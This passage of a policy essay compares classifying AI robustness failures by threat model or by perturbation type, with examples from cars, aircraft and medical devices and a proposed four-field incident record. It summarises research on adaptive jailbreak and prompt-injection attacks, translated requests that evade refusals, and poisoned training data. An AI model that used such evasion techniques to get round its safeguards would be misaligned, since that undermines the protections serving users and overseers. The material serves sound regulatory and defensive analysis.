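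In one of their attack scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. They recommend adversarial training and other measures to make the network robust to physical changes.

The tables by Pavlitska and colleagues also show how hard it is to separate accidents from attacks. The hazard analysis, which normally covers failures without an attacker, includes "crafted adversarial inputs", while the threat analysis includes a shift in the data that can happen without anyone causing it. They conclude that the same sensitivity to small changes leads to accidents and enables attacks. They assigned the ratings themselves, without incident data or a panel of experts, so the study demonstrates a procedure but does not measure the risks. It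 also does not test whether the joint method or two separate teams would find more problems.

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed in 2013, starts from the harm. It adapts a safety method called STPA, which has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a collision at a junction.
2. Draw the control structure, including the camera, the software and the brakes.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as failing to brake at a stop sign.
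4. Work out how each could happen.

STPA-Sec includes deliberate causes in the last step of the analysis. Dirt, a vandal's sticker, a prank and a computed patch all go in one list of causes for "fails to brake at a stop sign", so analysts can add a cause without establishing intent. Carmakers may already know basic STPA, since an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example.

Causes on a shared list still need different tests. Engineers need to measure how often dirt obscures signs and search for harmful patches. They also need to know how the risks affect each other. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) proposes an integrated analysis based on a copula, a function that describes how random quantities depend on one another. Such a model could account for an attack making a fault more likely, or the reverse, but it would need data on how the two are linked.

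### Aircraft

European aviation guidance keeps safety and security closer together. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works with them. The paper places safety assessment and information security within one "trustworthiness analysis". EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. A separate part, "learning assurance", covers the data, the system's operating conditions, and the model's stability and robustness.

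For a camera that detects runways, worn paint would mainly be a matter for learning assurance, while a pattern someone projected onto the runway would be a security threat. The applicant would still treat the two differently, but the security assessment covers whatever affects safety, so there is a clear way to include the projected pattern in the safety argument. EASA proposed its first formal guidance on AI trustworthiness only in November 2025, so it is too early to tell whether this arrangement leaves fewer gaps than the car standards.

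### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate procedures for changes in performance and for cybersecurity. A maker that expects to update an AI model can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan could cover retraining an X-ray classifier for a new type of scanner.

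Cybersecurity has its own legal basis, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Makers must submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities, along with a list of the device's software components. The legal test depends partly on connectivity, but some attacks on a classifier don't need a network. For example, someone could stick a misleading marker on a patient before the X-ray.

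The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices partly reconnects accidents and attacks. It recommends monitoring for performance drift, a decline that can occur when patients or equipment change. Its cybersecurity section also lists drift as something an attacker could cause by changing the data.

The distinction matters when the maker chooses a remedy. Retraining on recent images may restore accuracy lost because of a new scanner, but it could build an attack into the model if someone has tampered with those images or their labels. A maker therefore needs to check where the recent data came from before using an approved plan to retrain, even if the decline looks like ordinary drift.

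## Whether regulators should classify by threat model or by perturbation

Whether regulators should classify by threat model or by perturbation depends partly on when they will use the categories. Regulators use them before a system goes on sale to decide which tests its provider must run, and after a failure to decide who investigates it and who may have to pay. Evidence about motives is often missing after a failure, but nobody needs it before the sale, because a provider can prepare for attackers without knowing whether any will turn up.

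### The case for threat models

Attackers differ in what they have to leave intact, and a good test has to reflect this. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter. The match has to stay watchable, but the pirate can crop it or film it off a television, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed. Someone banned from a building needs a disguise that a guard will accept. A spammer can write anything that delivers the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. A standard set of blurred photographs would represent none of these attacks well.

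It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds a model, their method produces a fixed distribution of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. The attack is then much like any other distribution shift. If attackers move second, they can study the defence and design an attack that it handles badly, so samples of past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

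*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but such evaluations typically use fixed sets of known attacks, or weak automated searches that take no account of the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. In a smaller comparison, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while a group of human testers eventually succeeded in all of them.

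The team assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power, so these figures don't estimate what ordinary attackers achieve. But they show that a low failure rate on a fixed test set is poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues point out that real attacks will inevitably differ from the examples a defence learned from. A new jailbreak is thus a distribution shift that an attacker chose, and a regulator who tested for it with one fixed set of data, as for a new X-ray machine, would get a misleading result.

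Threat models also help assign duties. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) studied add-ons for AI agents that do things their descriptions leave out. A developer who forgot to mention a function should be asked for better documentation, but if the developer hid it on purpose, someone has to review the add-on individually. Of the mismatches the study attributed to one of these causes, 80.1% were non-adversarial and 19.9% adversarial. A registry that treated them all as attacks would devote about four-fifths of its reviews to careless developers, while one that treated them all as documentation errors would leave the malicious add-ons in place.

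One objection to classifying by threat model is that nobody may know the intent. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in published documents, classifies 35% of them as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and about 30% fit neither label. Those documents describe possible risks and were written without time pressure, so an investigator with one camera image will often know less about intent.

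Even when the facts are clear, people can disagree about whose intent counts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm from AI agents by the operator's intent. It lists prompt injection under unintentional harm because the operator meant no harm, although whoever wrote the injected text acted deliberately. Under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which focuses on the outsider instead, the same event would count as an attack.

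The objection is serious for incident reports and court cases. It is a weak objection to a threat model that a provider writes before selling a system, because that document describes what an attacker could do, not what anyone did. For example, a carmaker can search for harmful stickers without believing that any particular sticker is an attack.

### The case for perturbation types

A tester can tilt a camera, translate a request or cover part of a sign without asking why anyone would do so. Testing this way is useful because some remedies don't depend on the cause. Gilmer and colleagues note that some junctions lack the stop sign they should have and that no detector finds every sign, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A car that slows down at an unmarked junction is safer whether the sign fell over or someone stole it.

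Attackers can also exploit ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. If a classifier misreads 9% of ordinary signs, this attack works 9% of the time. If a defence against tiny pixel changes raises the error rate to 12%, the attack works more often. Many of the defences they reviewed increased ordinary errors. Measuring performance on common changes therefore gives some information about security, particularly against attackers with no technical skill.

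A regulator can extend this approach to changes that nobody has listed. Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping whole families of changes out of training and using them only in the test. For example, a developer might train on blurred and rotated signs, then test on signs with lines drawn across them. Gilmer and colleagues consider this more reliable than trying to measure the worst case within a narrow set, because later work had overturned the reported results of 18 defences measured that way. They accept that it is of limited use against an intelligent attacker, who can look for a change outside every family in the test.

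The main weakness of classifying by perturbation is that somebody has to choose the perturbation set. By 2018, one classifier of handwritten digits had withstood every published attack that limited how much each pixel could change. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits alone and changed the background without limit. People could still read the digits, but the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, typically after about six tries and without any knowledge of the model. The original test accurately measured resistance to the chosen perturbations, but an attacker would not need to stay within that set.

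### Treating nature as an opponent

A regulator could avoid having to determine motive by requiring every system to withstand the worst change in the set specified for it. This threat model treats natural changes as if an attacker had chosen them, which can make the requirement too strict.

A simple learning problem shows why. Suppose a system has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1, above which a sensor reading means danger. If readings arrive at random, the system soon narrows down the cut-off and makes few mistakes. But suppose an opponent chooses each reading, hears the system's guess and then reveals the right answer. The opponent can always choose a reading in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie, and declare the guess wrong. Each mistake halves the range but never reduces it to nothing, so the system keeps making mistakes forever.

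*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes the general result that learning against a worst-case opponent can be much harder than learning from random data, but that the extra difficulty largely disappears if the opponent is "smoothed". Roughly, a smoothed opponent has to spread its choices out and cannot pick one exact point. Fog and a crooked camera are closer to this kind of opponent. Fog may last for days and a camera may stay crooked for years, but neither is aimed at the one angle in a thousand that causes an error. For accidents, a limit on failures in the worst 1% of conditions is therefore a more reasonable standard than a ban on any failure.

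The same question arises when a defence against attacks reduces ordinary accuracy. Let a and a′ be the accuracy of an undefended model on ordinary and attacked inputs, and b and b′ the accuracy of a defended one. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the defended model makes fewer errors overall when

q > (a − b) / [(a − b) + (b′ − a′)]

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Robey and colleagues, ordinary training gave 94.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 1.3% under attack, while adversarial training gave 84.4% and 47.1%. The adversarially trained model is better only if attackers supply more than about 18% of the images (10.0 / (10.0 + 45.8)). If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

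Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. A regulator who requires worst-case resistance for every system is in effect assuming that an attacker is always present. That may be right for a filter that criminals constantly probe, but it would be hard to justify for a model that counts birds.

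### Five criteria

A classification scheme is useful to a regulator if two assessors would put the same case in the same class, testers can tell from the class what to do, few cases fall outside the scheme, the scheme makes clear who has to act, and it still works when attackers invent something new.

Agreement is harder to achieve than it looks. If two assessors sort 100 misread signs into accidents and attacks and agree on 90 of them, the result sounds good. But if each calls 90% of the signs accidents, they would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

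κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because attacks are rare, the percentage of agreement can be high even when there is much disagreement about which cases are attacks.

Studies of incident databases suggest that people agree more easily about what happened than about why. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The study therefore treats its findings about failure as provisional. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that differences between annotators were hard to reduce, even with a taxonomy designed partly to reduce them.

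In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had two language models independently classify a sample of AI incidents. Over three runs, agreement between the models (κ) was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.86 to 0.92 on the company that provided the system, but 0.66 to 0.84 on who deployed it. Both models came from the same developer, so they may share mistakes, although the main one also agreed closely with a human coder. None of these studies directly compares threat models with perturbation types, but they support the narrower point that visible facts are easier to classify than causes and roles.

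The table shows which scheme does better for each group of cases. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about each group, not measurements.

| Case | Two assessors would agree | A test follows | Fewer gaps remain | Responsibility is clear | Survives new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical patches | Perturbation type | Threat model | Perturbation type | Threat model | Threat model |
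| Natural worst cases | Perturbation type | Neither alone | Perturbation type | Neither | Perturbation type |
| Misleading cues | Neither | Perturbation type | Perturbation type | Neither | Neither |
| Poisoned data | Neither | Threat model | Perturbation type | Threat model | Threat model |
| Jailbreaks | Perturbation type | Neither alone | Neither | Threat model | Threat model |

Classifying by perturbation type does better on agreement and gaps, while classifying by threat model does better on responsibility and new attacks. Neither scheme is better in a clear majority of the cells, and adding them up would be a mistake because regulators who write test rules have different needs from those who investigate crashes.

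For natural worst cases, the perturbation type gives a tester the range of camera angles but no rule for choosing which ones to test. A threat model would provide a rule if it assumed someone who keeps trying angles, but not if the only cause is a loose screw. The plate's owner, the camera's installer or the provider might be responsible for the screw, and classifying the case as "rotation" also doesn't help determine which.

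Misleading cues are hard to classify because assessors have to find them first. Different assessors may blame the same misclassified X-ray on the scanner, the patients or the letter in the corner. Once someone suspects the letter, they can test this by swapping the markers. But a list of known cues will not include undiscovered ones, and a threat model would not normally cover a cue that nobody planted.

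Poisoned data creates a different problem for agreement. A developer who never had a clean copy of the training data can't describe how it was changed. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that motives can be just as hard to identify, because identical training sets can arise from an attack or from cat owners who like hats. Classifying by perturbation leaves fewer gaps here only if the perturbation types include changes to training data, and many lists, such as those for blur and fog, cover only inputs.

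Both schemes leave gaps when applied to jailbreaks. A threat model assumes an attacker, so it leaves out a Bengali speaker who gets an unsafe answer by accident. Classifying by perturbation, using a list of languages, tenses and styles, covers that speaker but not disguises that haven't been invented yet. The jailbreak test therefore also needs both a broad sample of how people actually write and an attacker who adapts to the refusals.

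The last column depends on how well the threat model is written. "The attacker can print a mark and stick it on the sign" covers patches that nobody has designed yet, whereas "the attacker uses one of these eight patterns" is a list of perturbations and will go out of date as new patterns appear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for categories based on technology. If these had been designed before the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

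### Asking what should be robust, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues would start from a system's use, its data and the type of model, rather than from attackers or a general list of perturbations. They use these to work out what should stay stable and under which changes, since the answers differ for each system. They build on Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. For a system that reads road signs, the target could be accuracy on stop signs and the modifier the marks on them. The domain could be marks that cover up to 20% of the sign, and the tolerance a drop in accuracy of two percentage points.

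This improves on the usual labels because a provider who fills in all four parts makes a claim that a test can refute, and two testers are much less likely to test different things.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the approach with two medical systems. One team built a classifier for kidney cancer and tested it with six kinds of attack. Another built one for signs of tuberculosis, trained it on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured how well their system separated the disease from other cases before and after the inputs changed. Tamponi and colleagues take this to show that small differences in context lead to very different tests.

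The comparison shows what the two teams chose to test, but their systems may have needed broader testing. The kidney images used for training and testing also came from different institutions, so a distribution shift was possible, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray. If a provider answers "robust to what?" with only one familiar kind of change, asking the question does not protect anyone from the others.

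The four parts also omit information a regulator needs. A domain of marks up to a certain size doesn't determine whether the tester should draw marks at random or search for the worst one, unless everyone agrees to read it as a guarantee about every mark in it. It also doesn't specify who could make the marks, which matters for deciding who has to prevent them.

Tamponi and colleagues address the choice of perturbations by proposing general standards for shared terms, more detailed standards for each field, and a public collection of methods where providers could add new tests and report problems. Each field would have its own list of perturbations, with their causes and possible remedies. A carmaker could then no longer make its own test easier by choosing a small sticker. The collection could also change faster than a formal standard, though someone would have to pay for its upkeep and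 decide which entries to trust.

### A record with four fields

A regulator can use different schemes for different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish legal definitions, which must be consistent because they create obligations, from taxonomies, several of which can usefully describe the same incident. The AI Act could keep its separate duties for accidents and attacks while providers and investigators describe each case using the same four fields: the perturbation set, the selection rule, who controls the change, and the stage at which it enters.

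The mathematics supports keeping the perturbation set and the selection rule apart. In the framework of Tibo and colleagues, Q describes how an image x may change, and ρ(x) is the share of changed versions that keep the classifier's original answer. A separate function H then turns this share into a score, which they average over the images:

score = E[H(ρ(x))]

If H leaves ρ unchanged, the score measures average stability. If H is 1 when ρ is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, an image counts only if practically no permitted change alters the answer. A record that gave only Q would therefore not determine the score.

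The other two fields come from threat models. "Who controls the change" replaces a question about intent with one about ability, which people can often answer in advance. The table shows the completed record for some pairs of cases that the usual labels separate.

| Case | Perturbation set | Selection rule | Who controls the change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number plate with a loose screw | Tilts up to 15 degrees | As often as each tilt occurs | Nobody | Use |
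| Number plate tilted to avoid tolls | Tilts up to 15 degrees | Worst of many tries | The driver | Use |
| Request from a Bengali speaker | The same requests in ten languages | Result for each language | A user who wants ordinary help | Use |
| Request translated to avoid a refusal | The same requests in ten languages | Any language that works | A user who wants a forbidden answer | Use |
| Mistaken labels | Wrong labels on up to 1% of training images | As annotators usually make them | Annotators | Training |
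| Poisoned labels | Wrong labels on up to 1% of training images | Most harmful choice | Anyone who can edit the labels | Training |

The two tests in each pair share the same set and stage, so one team could collect the data for both and change only how it chooses from that data. The prank on a road sign, which a carmaker's safety and security teams could each leave to the other, would have a row like any other mark.

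Investigators may not know who controlled a change, so the record's field for this needs a way to express doubt. One scheme that Sidhu and colleagues describe has its users mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and the same labels would work here. Some cases won't fit any listed perturbation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires every incident within its scope to have at least one mechanism of failure, and it marks the cases that its list doesn't cover. If the number of marked cases grows, the list needs revision.

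Assessors also have more chances to disagree when the record has more fields. If two assessors agree on each field 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four only 81% of the time. A regulator should therefore try the record on a few hundred old incidents and calculate κ for each field before making the record compulsory. If assessors cannot agree on who controls a change, regulators can still use that field to plan tests before sale, but they should not use it to decide which authority handles an incident.

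### The record for one misread sign

Suppose a car misreads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, drives into a junction and kills someone. The maker completed the record before selling the car, and investigators complete it again after the crash.

| Field | Before sale | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Flat marks on up to 20% of a stop sign, in daylight, at 5 to 50 metres | A sticker on 12% of the sign, in daylight, at 30 metres |
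| Selection rule | Random draw from photographed marks, and a search for the worst printable mark | Unknown, but 1 in 200 random stickers of this size causes the same error |
| Who controls the change | Nobody, or anyone who can reach the sign | A person (known), perhaps an attacker (potential) |
| Stage of entry | Use | Use (known), perhaps also training (potential) |

The entries before sale call for two tests on the same set of marks. In the first, the maker draws 299 marks at random. If the car reads every sign correctly, the maker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such marks cause an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. In the second, testers search the set for marks that cause errors, and they need to report how many they tried and what they knew about the model. If the car has a filter for suspicious stickers, the testers should know how it works, for the reasons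 Nasr and colleagues give. Checking for a possible backdoor also requires finding out where the training pictures of stop signs came from.

The crash doesn't prove that the random test was wrong. If 1 in 200 stickers causes the error, the failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the maker's claimed limit of 1%. The regulator may decide that this limit was too high for an error that can kill people, but that wouldn't mean the maker tested dishonestly.

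A certificate based on the record would list both results. If Article 15 applied to the car, the random draw would mainly support the robustness duty in paragraph 4, and the search would mainly support the cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5, so the maker could collect evidence for both duties at once. A buyer could also see what the certificate doesn't cover, such as marks at night or marks on more than 20% of the sign. Listing both results matters when a cybersecurity certificate gives a presumption of compliance with only one of these duties, since the words "certified as robust" wouldn't show which one.

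Incident reporting has to start before anyone knows the cause. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, and Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days in other cases. If these rules applied to the car, the manufacturer would have ten days. It could describe the sticker in that time, but finding out who made the sticker might take months. With the four-field record, the manufacturer can report the visible facts on time, mark the rest as potential, and correct the record later without moving the incident to another category.

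Reports also need enough detail to explain the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models that calls for the chain of events, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, and a root-cause analysis. For the sign, "someone attached a sticker" describes part of the chain. A root cause would be closer to "the model treats dark horizontal marks as digits". That explanation holds regardless of who attached the sticker, and it identifies a fault engineers can work on.

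Most misread signs cause no deaths, and the Act's definition doesn't include near misses. A maker might therefore collect hundreds of harmless misreadings and not have to report any of them, although they would be the best evidence of which marks are dangerous. Asking for the record in these cases too, perhaps as a yearly summary, would take little work compared with a full investigation. Both drivers' complaints and the car's logs should count. A car that misreads a sign with high confidence may record nothing unusual, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

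The labels "accident" and "attack" can do the most harm in liability cases, because each suggests an answer to a question that a court has to examine. Proof that someone computed the sticker establishes who made the mark, but not whether the manufacturer should have prepared for it. If the manufacturer's search covered stickers of this size and missed this one, the dispute is about whether the search was thorough enough. If the manufacturer tested only random marks, the dispute is about whether it should have expected an attacker. If a vandal with no interest in cars put the sticker there, the manufacturer can't blame an attack, but it can point to the random test and argue about the tolerance.

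The record should also distinguish the person who changed the input from the company that deployed the system. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database lists hackers as "deployers" of a Meta AI system, alongside Meta, because they had exploited it. Similarly, a careless entry for the crash could list the person with the sticker as an operator of the car. A court would be unlikely to make that mistake, but an insurer or regulator who counts incidents by deployer easily could, which would make the maker's record look better than it was.
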